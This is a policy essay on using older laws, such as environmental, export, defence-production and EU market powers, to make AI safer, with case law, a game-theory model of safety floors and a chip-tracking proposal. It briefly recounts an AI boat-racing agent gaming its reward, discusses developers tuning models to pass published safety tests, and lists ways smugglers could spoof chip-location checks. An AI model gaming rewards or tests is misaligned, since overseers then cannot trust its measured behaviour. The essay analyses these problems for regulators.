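The argument against counting co-benefits is based on the statute. Congress wrote this section about hazardous pollutants and dealt with fine particles elsewhere in the Clean Air Act, with different procedures. If co-benefits alone can justify a mercury rule, the EPA could impose very expensive limits on a pollutant that does almost no harm and avoid the procedures for regulating the harmful one. The agency also argued that putting a dollar value on all of mercury's harms would not have justified the rule. Many of the harms it had left out were illnesses, which it values less than deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA Reconsiders Benefits of Mercury and Air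 Toxics Limits*.

The EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023) replied by quoting the Court's 2015 instruction to pay attention to the "advantages and disadvantages" of the agency's decision. Fewer deaths from fine particles are an advantage. The EPA was already counting indirect costs, such as changes in fuel supply and at power plants that the rule did not cover. Scalia's opinion had also treated any harm that a rule does to people's health as a cost, so it would be strange to count deaths that a rule causes by accident but ignore those it prevents.

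The economic case for counting all of a rule's effects is strong, because a life saved from fine particles is worth the same whichever pollutant the rule names. But a large co-benefit doesn't show that the rule is a good way to get it. If a direct limit on particles would save the same lives for half the money, the mercury rule should get little credit for them. And if another rule will remove the particles anyway, crediting the mercury rule with the lives saved would count them twice.

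In 2023, the EPA avoided depending on this argument by concluding that the hazardous pollutants alone justified regulation. It offered the co-benefits as further support. It had also found that the rule cost much less than the $9.6 billion forecast, because companies installed fewer controls than expected and paid less for them.

The 2012 limits are still in force. The EPA kept them even in 2020, when it decided that regulating power plants was not appropriate. Coal plants released 90% less mercury in 2021 than before the rule, according to the EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), though many of them had closed or cut production because gas was cheap. The Biden administration tightened the limits in 2024, but the Trump administration repealed that change in February 2026, effective 27 April.

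*Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) compares the two administrations' estimates of costs and benefits for 2028 to 2037. In 2024 the EPA expected costs of $790 million, health benefits of $260 million from less fine particle and ozone pollution, and climate benefits of $130 million. Even with co-benefits, the benefits it could put a dollar value on were about half the costs. In 2026 it counted $670 million in savings for power plants but did not put a dollar value on the extra fine particles, ozone or carbon dioxide, mostly because the effects were uncertain. It expects the repeal to raise mercury emissions by 23% in 2030, but says the remaining risk is low. It estimates that the cancer risk from other toxic metals under the 2012 limits is at most 0.3 in a million.

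The EPA no longer puts a money value on the effect that once supplied 99.9% of the rule's benefits. No court ordered this, and the particles are as dangerous as before. A rule that officials defend mainly by its side effects is therefore vulnerable to a change in how the agency counts benefits.

### Giving the real reason

The mercury rule at least regulated mercury, as Congress had provided. Officials who use a law for a different goal may be tempted to hide that goal, and American courts can rule against them if they do.

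In 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that the law allowed a citizenship question. But it sent the decision back because the reason Ross gave "seems to have been contrived". Lawyers call such a false reason a pretext. The government then dropped the question.

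In its ruling, the Court said that judges should not reject a decision just because officials also had reasons they did not state. Ross lost because the evidence of how he made the decision did not fit his explanation. An official who wants AI safeguards from a law on another subject is therefore safer saying so openly, if the law allows that goal.

The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models raises a similar suspicion. Commerce cited military-intelligence uses but lifted the order once Anthropic had strengthened a safeguard. The department could reply that its reason was genuine, because a model with better safeguards is less useful to a foreign army. A court would probably never have examined that reason, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on which the census ruling rested. A company can still claim that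 an export order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win.

### Big decisions under old laws

An official who is open about the goal can still lose in court if the old law doesn't grant enough authority. In 2015 the EPA set limits on carbon dioxide from power plants that assumed a national shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power. It relied on its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction", which it had previously used to make individual plants run more cleanly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by six votes to three. It applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance.

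A few months earlier, the Court had blocked a more obvious case of repurposing. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, had used its power over working conditions to require 84 million employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19 or take regular tests. The majority said that Congress had let OSHA regulate dangers at work, and that people could catch Covid anywhere. Someone could make a similar objection if OSHA tried to regulate frontier models on the grounds that office workers use them.

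*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also made smaller cases harder for agencies to win. Since 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable, even when the judges would have read it differently. *Loper Bright* ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently since Congress passed the law. An agency that puts an old law to a new use has no such record. Commerce's advice in 2009 and 2014 that hosted computing is not an export would count against the department if it now argued the opposite.

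But the Court also recognised that Congress sometimes gives agencies discretion deliberately, by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The health-data law, for example, requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards. HHS could probably apply that requirement to hospitals' AI tools without much trouble, since those tools handle the same patient records.

The Supreme Court again considered a new use of an old power in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports, and President Trump had used it to put tariffs on goods from almost every country. Six justices held that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. The law lists nine actions a president may take, including blocking and prohibiting transactions, but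 not imposing tariffs. When Congress does allow tariffs, it says so and sets limits. No earlier president had read the law as allowing tariffs in the almost 50 years since it was passed.

The six disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied it, while Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Justice Kavanaugh argued in the main dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone. He accepted, however, that Congress may intend to give presidents more flexibility on national security. Venable's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) predicts that the decision will influence how lower courts judge claims of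 executive power.

The ruling leaves the government quite a lot of room to regulate AI. It struck down a tax, whereas an order that stops a transaction uses powers listed in the emergency law. A company fighting an AI export order could not count on five justices to apply the major questions doctrine, though it might win on the ordinary meaning of "export". Scale would also matter. The Court's past cases involved $430 billion in student loans or the future of the coal industry, and an order against two models for less than three weeks is much smaller. A permanent licence system for every frontier model, built on a law that doesn't mention AI, would look much more like the cases the government has lost.

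### The case for using old laws

In *Old Statutes, New Problems*, law professors Freeman and Spence (2014) defend agencies that apply old laws to new problems. A divided Congress rarely updates its laws, so someone else has to decide whether they cover problems that arise later. Freeman and Spence argue that agencies are better placed to decide this than courts, because agencies know the subject and answer to the president and Congress, who can punish them if they go too far. Their main examples are the EPA's work on climate change and the federal energy regulator's work on electricity markets. In both, they find that officials moved carefully and considered how politicians and judges would react.

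The Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 is an older example of the practice at its best. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, opens its discussion of the article with it. The law banned people from dumping refuse in navigable waters, to keep the way clear for ships, and officials used it for that purpose for about two-thirds of a century. In the 1960s the Supreme Court let the government use it against polluters, and in 1970 President Nixon based a national system of pollution permits on it. A court halted the permits a year later, but this use of the law had given Congress a model and a reason to act quickly. In 1972 Congress passed the Clean Water Act, which set up its own permit system.

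The strongest objection is that Congress may have failed to act because most of its members didn't want to. Before the EPA wrote its 2015 climate rule, Congress had considered and rejected similar schemes, and the majority in *West Virginia* counted this against the agency. Freeman and Spence also wrote in 2014, when courts still deferred to agencies on unclear laws. Their argument that someone must adapt old laws is still as strong, but judges now have more say over who does it.

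Political oversight is also a less reliable check than their account suggests. It can restrain agencies, but it can also make them reverse their positions, as the six answers on mercury show. Companies that have to plan ten years ahead find it hard to rely on a legal interpretation that may last only four years.

### The Defense Production Act and AI safety tests

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 put all of this to work on frontier models. Congress had passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could get factories to make what the military needed. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies, which Commerce has long used to survey industries that supply the military. Biden used this power to make AI developers report:

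- their training plans, and how they protected training from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were guarding them
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, and the steps taken to reduce any danger.

The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The order set no standard that models had to meet and gave officials no power to stop a release. It also didn't require developers to run the tests, so a company that ran none would have had no results to report.

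Critics, including Republican members of Congress and free-market groups, said this stretched a law about wartime production far beyond its purpose. The Act lets the government collect information to administer it, but critics saw no connection between chatbot safety and the supply of tanks. Supporters answered that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that the military can't plan to use AI models without knowing whether they are reliable and secure. The Commerce Department made the second argument in September 2024, when it proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports.

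The reporting duty would have had a fair chance in court. Biden stated the safety goal openly, so a claim of pretext would have been weak. Reporting places little burden on a large developer, which makes it hard to call the duty a major question, although critics could point out that nobody had used the Act for AI safety before. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would have had to decide whether safety tests for commercial models were "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. Those words leave officials some discretion, and the link to defence is easier to see for a model that can help with cyberattacks than for one used for creative writing. Because the power is one to request information, it would have been a much weaker basis for requiring safeguards.

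No court ever ruled on it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty after less than 15 months, and Commerce never issued the final regulation. Freeman and Spence's political check worked in the sense that voters chose a president who had promised to repeal the order, but nothing replaced the duty at federal level. California legislators later used the same threshold in SB 53, a law they passed specifically for AI safety.

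### The European test

Every EU law must be based on a treaty article that gives the EU the power to make it, and no article covers AI safety. The most useful one for product rules is Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. The treaties forbid it to harmonise them simply to protect public health, so governments and companies have asked the Court of Justice to decide when a market law is really a health law.

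The leading case concerns a 1998 directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The EU based it on the internal market article that preceded Article 114. Germany, which had voted against the directive, asked the court to annul it. The court did so on 5 October 2000, in the judgment known as *Tobacco Advertising*.

Under the court's test, the law must genuinely aim to remove obstacles to trade or noticeable distortions of competition. If it aims to prevent future obstacles, they must be likely to arise. Differences between national rules are not enough on their own, because almost any subject would then qualify. A ban on tobacco adverts in magazines could pass, since a magazine that is legal in one country might be illegal in another. But the directive also banned adverts on posters, in cinemas and on hotel ashtrays and parasols, which hardly anyone trades across borders.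 Nor did it guarantee that products complying with it could be sold everywhere in the EU.

The court added that if a law passes this test, it doesn't matter that protecting health was a decisive factor in lawmakers' choices. In 2003 the EU adopted a narrower ban, covering the press, radio, the internet and sponsorship of cross-border events. Germany challenged that too and lost in 2006. European lawmakers can therefore care mainly about safety and say so, as long as the law also actually improves how the market works. An American official using a trade power for safety has no such general permission.

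This explains why the AI Act begins with the internal market although much of it is about safety and fundamental rights. The stated reason was that countries were starting to consider their own AI rules, and a company might otherwise have to build a different system for each one. An AI system that complies with the Act can be sold throughout the EU, and national governments can't add restrictions unless the Act allows them, a guarantee the tobacco directive lacked. Article 114 is also politically attractive because no single government can veto a law based on it. Certain limits on police use of AI, such as those on facial recognition in public places, need a second legal basis, the treaty article on data protection.

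The Act would probably pass the test. Its weakest point is the chapter on general-purpose models, because hardly any EU country had a law on them when the Act was adopted, so the obstacles to trade were mostly predicted. But models cross borders easily, and Italy has since made AI rules. It is too late for a government to ask the court to annul the Act directly, but a developer fined by the Commission could still argue that the EU had no power to adopt the rule the developer broke.

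Basing the Act on the EU's power to regulate its market also affects what the Act can cover. Its duties for general-purpose models depend on a company placing the model on the EU market. A developer that keeps a powerful model for its own research and never offers it in Europe largely escapes them, however dangerous the model would be if it got out. SB 53, which California based on its general power to protect the public, covers some risks from models that a developer uses only internally.

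## Why might a company obey such a rule without making its AI safer?

A company can fully obey an indirect rule while its AI gets no safer, or even gets more dangerous. The rule may bind a deployer when the developer is better placed to act. A company may design its product around the regulator's test and neglect whatever the test leaves out. Or technology may change so that what the rule regulates is no longer connected with safety. In each case, the required measure can itself be sensible. Fuel economy standards caused a different problem, because they encouraged lighter cars, which could themselves be dangerous.

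### A game between developer and deployer

Rules for business in general mostly bind companies that deploy AI, such as banks and hospitals. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to show that requiring a bank to make its chatbot safer can make the finished chatbot less safe, because the developer leaves more of the safety work to the bank.

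Their model describes an AI product by two numbers, its performance and its safety. The regulator and the companies act in this order:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the deployer or both.
2. The developer builds a model with some level of performance and safety.
3. The deployer adds to either or both and sells the product.
4. The two companies share the revenue.

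Either company can pull out, which leaves both with nothing. In the paper's first version, they bargain over their shares before the developer builds anything, while the revised version takes the shares as given.

The mechanism is easiest to follow with safety alone. Let x be the safety that the developer builds in, y the safety of the finished product, and s the developer's share of the revenue:

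developer's profit = s × r × y − c₀ × x²

deployer's profit = (1 − s) × r × y − c₁ × (y − x)²

Here r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, while c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because of the squares, each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the deployer adds safety until the next bit would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. It therefore adds 0.25, however much safety the developer has already built. The developer makes the same calculation and also builds 0.25. The product's safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.50/2 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

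Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.40 for the deployer, which is below the product's current safety of 0.50. If the developer builds no safety, the deployer has to add the whole 0.40 itself. This costs the deployer 0.40², or 0.16, and brings in 0.20, so it still makes 0.04 and stays in the business. The developer earns 0.20 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before the rule. It therefore builds no safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

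Without the floor, the developer would have lost money by doing this. The deployer would have added only 0.25, and the developer would have earned 0.125. The rule changes the developer's choice by guaranteeing that the deployer will do the work.

The first and last rows of the table are examples from the paper, and the middle two apply its formulas to other floors.

| Rule | Developer builds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
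|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.40 for the deployer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 0.60 for the deployer | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any deployer floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A floor below that range has no effect, and one moderately above it raises safety, although at 0.60 the developer takes all the profit. A rule is therefore dangerous when it requires slightly less than companies already do. Indirect rules could easily fall into that range, since regulators design them for another goal and have little reason to find out how safe AI products already are.

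Laufer and colleagues prove that such a harmful floor exists however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They don't show that the damage is large. In their worked example safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, and with the equal shares and costs used here it can't fall by more than a quarter. The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share grows.

Floors can still lower safety when the companies also choose how much to spend on performance. Laufer and colleagues simulated 105,651 combinations of floors for their revised version and again found some that did. In simulations of the first version, when only the deployer had a floor, the developer spent its money on performance and left safety to the deployer.

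### Floors on both companies

In the last row of the table, the product is twice as safe as without a rule, and both companies earn more. A simple promise could not have produced this result. If the developer built 0.50 voluntarily, the deployer would still add only 0.25. The deployer would earn 0.31, but the developer would earn 0.125, less than it would have earned without the extra work. With a floor on the deployer, the developer knows that its extra work will pay off. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation.

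They also prove that, for any split of the revenue, floors slightly above what each company would do anyway leave both better off. But weak floors on both companies can still reduce safety. In the example, floors of 0.05 for the developer and 0.40 for the deployer again lower it to 0.40. In the model, a floor on the developer alone never lowers safety, but it may raise safety less than well-chosen floors on both would.

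The harmful result depends on the deployer being able to do the developer's safety work. A bank can screen a chatbot's answers with its own classifier, so a developer might well leave that job to the bank. But a bank can't guard the weights on the developer's servers, so a rule for banks gives the developer no reason to guard them less carefully. The result also depends on the assumption that safer products earn more. If buyers paid nothing extra for safety, the developer would have built none and would have nothing to cut.

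The paper's model also assumes that companies always obey the floor and that the deployer never undoes the developer's work. In practice, training an AI model further for a particular use can weaken its safety, as a footnote in the revised version acknowledges. A floor on the deployer could then do some good that the paper's model leaves out.

The good result is harder to achieve because the regulator has to set the floors high enough to have an effect but low enough that neither company pulls out. That requires a fair idea of what safety costs each company, which an agency writing a privacy or electricity rule is unlikely to have.

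A frontier developer also has customers in many industries. A minimum safety standard that applied only to hospitals would affect a small part of its revenue, probably too little to make it cut safety for everyone. If the developer did cut safety, customers in other industries would be worst off, because no rule would make them replace the safety it had removed. The paper is theoretical and doesn't report a case of a developer doing this.

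*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) instead recommends that regulation target use cases and impact. But it also finds that the chain of companies behind generative AI does not fit the assumptions underlying existing rules. The two papers are compatible, since a rule on uses can be strong or can accompany a rule on developers. An old rule that happens to cover a bank's chatbot may be neither strong nor accompanied by a rule on developers.

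In the model, safety falls only when the finished product ends up exactly at the required minimum. Products that used to exceed a standard and now just meet it are therefore a warning sign. A tester could check further by comparing the developer's AI models from before and after the rule, without the deployer's additions. If the newer one refuses fewer dangerous requests while deployers spend more on filters, the rule has probably shifted safety work from the developer to deployers instead of increasing it. A banking or health regulator would normally see only the finished product and miss this.

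### Cars built for one dummy

Even when a rule binds the right company, the company may do only what its test measures. In 1994 the US government began to require new cars to protect people in side-impact crashes, as measured by a test with a single crash-test dummy. The dummy was about 5 feet 8 inches (173 cm) tall and weighed about 170 pounds (77 kg), like an average American man of the 1960s. According to Wu's 2022 thesis, *Essays on the Role of Metrics in Innovation*, the Department of Transportation chose that body to save money and trouble by reusing parts from older dummies.

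Wu (2025), in *Measurement for Dummies?*, examined who benefited. Carmakers redesign their models at different times, so cars from before and after the change were on the road in the same years. This let Wu compare death rates in similar crashes between the two groups, while allowing for differences between models and production years.

UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard* reports that the study covers more than 29,000 crashes between 1991 and 2007. The risk of death fell by about 72% for people close to the dummy's height and weight, but by only about 41% for everyone else. In the thesis, the pattern held for both men and women, which suggests that body size itself matters, not just sex.

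Manufacturers differed a great deal. Wu looked for two traits that might explain why:

- Commitment to safety, judged by whether a company that learned of a fault acted before the government ordered a recall.
- Skill in measurement, judged by how often its patents from before 1994 cited research on measuring and testing. Wu reviewed nearly 4,000 patents for this.

Companies with both traits cut the risk of death by about 54% across people of all sizes. Companies with neither cut it by about 63% for people of the dummy's size, with no statistically significant improvement for anyone else. They may still have helped other people by an amount too small for the data to show. Since Wu didn't assign these traits at random, other differences between the companies could explain part of the gap.

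The companies with little testing skill mostly added steel and padding. This made a car about 39 pounds (18 kg) heavier and lowered its fuel economy by roughly one mile per gallon, so a safety rule worked against the fuel economy standards. Companies with better measurement skills largely avoided the extra weight, probably because they could show that lighter, more expensive materials were worth the money.

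The test still saved many lives, including those of people who didn't resemble the dummy. But the government was slow to correct the test's bias. A later upgrade added head protection and a dummy representing a small woman, and officials expected the new requirements to save over 300 lives a year, according to Quality Digest. Vogel (2026) objects that the small female dummies in use are scaled-down male dummies, closer in size to a small teenager than to an average woman. *Car-crash injury risks are higher for women* (McMurray and McAvoy, 2025) describes the government's move towards a more realistic female dummy, which the Transportation Department approved in November 2025. According to UCLA Anderson Review, that dummy is unlikely to come into wide use soon.

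AI developers have similar reasons to concentrate on tests. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser and colleagues (2026) write that entire development pipelines are now built around standard tests and safety audits, whose results are increasingly public. As companies work to improve a score, it becomes a worse guide to what it should measure. Gasser and colleagues argue that the usual response, building a better test, treats each failure as a separate technical problem, so oversight is always catching up.

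Indirect rules make this worse. The designers of the side-impact test wanted to protect everyone in the car, so a carmaker that shared their aim knew how to go beyond the test. But suppose a privacy regulator tests whether a chatbot reveals people's addresses. A conscientious developer might also protect medical records, which would improve privacy but wouldn't make the chatbot less likely to help someone build a weapon.

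Wu found the gap by comparing people who resembled the dummy with people who didn't. A similar check for AI would compare a model's behaviour on the official test with its behaviour on similar questions the developer has never seen. Suppose a regulator publishes 500 dangerous requests, and a developer raises its model's refusal rate on them from 80% to 99%. If the rate on a secret set of equally dangerous requests rises only from 80% to 82%, the developer has mostly trained the model to refuse the published requests. A small gap is normal, but one that grows each year suggests that the test is becoming a worse measure of safety.

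The secret set can reveal this only if it covers the relevant danger. Wu could also check real crashes, because American crash records include victims' height and weight. Similar records of how people misuse AI models would show whether a better score meant less harm.

### A proxy that stops working

A proxy is something measurable that a rule regulates in place of what lawmakers care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes what happens when a legal rule relies on a proxy that doesn't work. The name comes from AI research, where proxies can fail in the same way. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, expecting it to try to win. The system learned to score more by driving in circles to collect bonuses, repeatedly crashing and catching fire without finishing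 the race.

The paper applies this idea to law by comparing a rule's purpose with its text, and with its effect once officials and courts apply it. A badly chosen proxy can cover too much or too little, but proxies are often still worth using because they make rules simple. The paper's example is a 55 mph limit, which is easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely, even though it bans some safe driving and allows some unsafe driving.

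American export controls on supercomputers show how a good proxy can become a poor one. They were meant to stop certain countries from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. The government used a computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), as the proxy. In 1991 it restricted exports of any computer above 195 MTOPS. Ordinary computers, including those from foreign companies, soon became much faster, so the Clinton administration raised the limit six times. The last increase, in 2000, brought it to 85,000 MTOPS, more than 400 times the original.

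In the late 1990s it also became possible to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, a problem that raising the limit couldn't solve. Suppose the limit is 12,300 MTOPS, as it was in 1999, and a weapons laboratory buys ten computers of 2,000 MTOPS each. Together they have a theoretical speed of 20,000 MTOPS, yet every seller has obeyed the rule. The government didn't replace the measure until 2006. According to the paper, the government had by then spent nearly seven years enforcing a limit with no significant connection to its purpose.

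According to the paper, the same problem is likely with rules that use computing power to identify dangerous AI models, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53. Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capability with less computing power. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. A developer may therefore be able to build a model that is as dangerous as those lawmakers meant to cover but falls below the threshold, and so have no obligations under the rule.

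These cases were chosen as examples of failure, so they don't show how often proxies fail. The paper also doesn't compare new technologies with older ones in any depth, so its claim that rules on new technology fail especially often is plausible but unproven.

Companies are more likely to obey a rule without making their AI safer when the rule was written for another goal, because its proxy can keep working for that goal after it stops working for safety. In the invented example of a tax on AI services, the detailed logs required for the tax happened to help investigators after an attack on a hospital. Suppose the ministry finds that daily totals are enough to calculate the tax and stops requiring the full logs. The rule now meets its stated purpose at a lower cost, and every company still complies, but the next investigators won't have the detailed logs.

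The paper's remedies could make this worse. The paper recommends that a rule state its purpose, so that courts interpret it accordingly, and that regular reviews check whether it achieves that purpose. For the tax, a court would then settle doubtful cases in the way that best protects revenue, and a review would check whether the money had come in, but neither would protect the logs.

The paper also recommends updating rules quickly, which requires someone to notice when they have failed. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply and kept selling them there. The department was watching for this problem, so it acted fairly quickly, restricting the new versions a year later. Officials who repurpose a power to make AI safer may watch in the same way, but when a rule affects safety only incidentally, nobody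 has the job of checking whether that effect has failed.

Some accidental connections are more durable than others. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol regardless of what regulators intended. The connection between tax logs and hospital security is weaker because it depends on an administrative choice that an official could quickly reverse.

A rule that has stopped working can also affect the politics of AI safety. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that weak rules might lead to stronger ones or make people feel that the existing rules are enough. It finds the evidence for either effect unclear.

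Someone has to measure safety separately from compliance to discover that a proxy has failed. Officials could have checked the supercomputer controls by comparing the fastest machine a buyer could assemble from unrestricted parts with the machines they were restricting. Testers could check a computing threshold by running the same tests for dangerous abilities on models just below and just above it. Investigators could check the tax logs by taking a sample each year and trying to reconstruct a staged attack from it. If they succeed less often while the ministry still reports full compliance, the logs have become less useful for safety.

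## Under what conditions does an indirect rule work for AI, and when is a direct law better?

An indirect rule has a good chance of making AI safer if it meets six conditions, but few real rules meet them all. A direct law meets several of them almost by design, though legislators may take years to pass one. One indirect rule, proposed in Congress, would track exported AI chips. It would probably make smuggling harder and could show governments where large amounts of computing power are, but not what anyone is doing with it.

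### Six tests

| Test | Earlier case | What supports the test |
|---|---|---|
| Does one measure serve both goals? | Catalytic converters cut exhaust pollution and needed petrol without lead | Evidence, including national blood surveys |
| Does the rule reach whoever controls the risk? | In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule for the deployer can make the product less safe | Reasoning from a mathematical model |
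| Does someone competent check the result? | Crash records showed that side-impact rules helped people of the test dummy's size most | Evidence from one study of cars |
| Does it bind in time? | The EU's radio clause dates from 2014 but bound manufacturers only in 2025 | Evidence on delays, and reasoning about how much they matter for AI |
| Does its authority hold? | A court in Rome annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI | Evidence from court rulings |
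| Can it survive the loss of its first goal? | Congress repealed the 55 mph limit after the oil shortage had passed | Evidence from a few cases |

A rule aimed at one goal also serves another if the cheapest way for a company to obey it serves both. Carmakers that met the exhaust limits as cheaply as possible still sold cars that needed unleaded petrol, but they could meet the fuel economy standards just by making lighter cars.

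Some of the tests matter more than others. A rule that has nothing to do with safety, or that binds a company that can't reduce the danger, won't help, however quick and lawful it is. But a rule that can't last once its original goal is gone may still do a lot of good before then, as the speed limit probably did for about 20 years.

Most of the evidence comes from cars and petrol, and nobody has measured whether a rule that passes all six tests makes AI safer.

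### Why Congress wants to track chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The restrictions govern sales, but officials have no routine way to find out where a chip goes afterwards. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for tracking chips, describes the arrest in October 2026 of a Californian businessman accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In such cases, investigators have reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

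The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way to verify that their chips have not been diverted. Its stated purpose is to keep computing power from rival countries. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's chairman says he wants confidence that chips don't end up with the Chinese military. The original bill, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), adds that detecting smuggling better could let the government relax export controls for friendly countries. Neither mentions oversight of frontier models, so any help the Act gave with that would be incidental.

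### How a location check works

The method that has attracted most attention measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how it would use features that advanced chips already have:

1. Each chip holds a secret key that identifies it.
2. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number.
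3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × response time / 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a response from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. But that radius also covers parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so one quick response doesn't establish which country the chip is in.

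A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. Using several landmark servers can narrow down the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using each server's past measurements to estimate a chip's most likely location, and comparing the estimate with data from internet providers.

Smugglers can hide a chip's location by routing its traffic indirectly. If the estimate assumes ordinary network speeds, they can use a fast private cable to make the chip seem closer than it is. They could also break into a landmark server and falsify its measurements. A chip in a crate can't respond, so the method can't track it between the factory and the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a register of where each chip should be and more landmarks near high-risk countries. The register would at least let an inspector notice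 when a chip that should have started responding never did.

The method is cheap for an industry this size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They rate the method as highly effective, but this is their own judgement, and they haven't tested it against smugglers.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking is feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond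 to questions about his account.

Nvidia's actions have since weakened the industry's case. On 30 November it announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software sends data from each server to an Nvidia service, and on newer chips it can confirm that the hardware is genuine. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that this figure measures how widely the tool is installed, not how well it stops diversion. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

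Tracking could also create new weaknesses. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares tracking with the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device with a government back door. A researcher found a major flaw in the device in 1994. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, from a think tank that supports the bill, replies that critics misrepresent the bill as a plan for satellite tracking or "kill switches". The comparison with Clipper is weak, since a chip can sign a number without revealing its owner's data, but software that answers outside messages does give hackers another target.

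### What chip locations could reveal about training runs

Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for the computing work that a group of chips does:

operations = peak speed × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and uses 40% of their capacity. The developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. With a tenth as many, the same training run would take nearly two and a half years.

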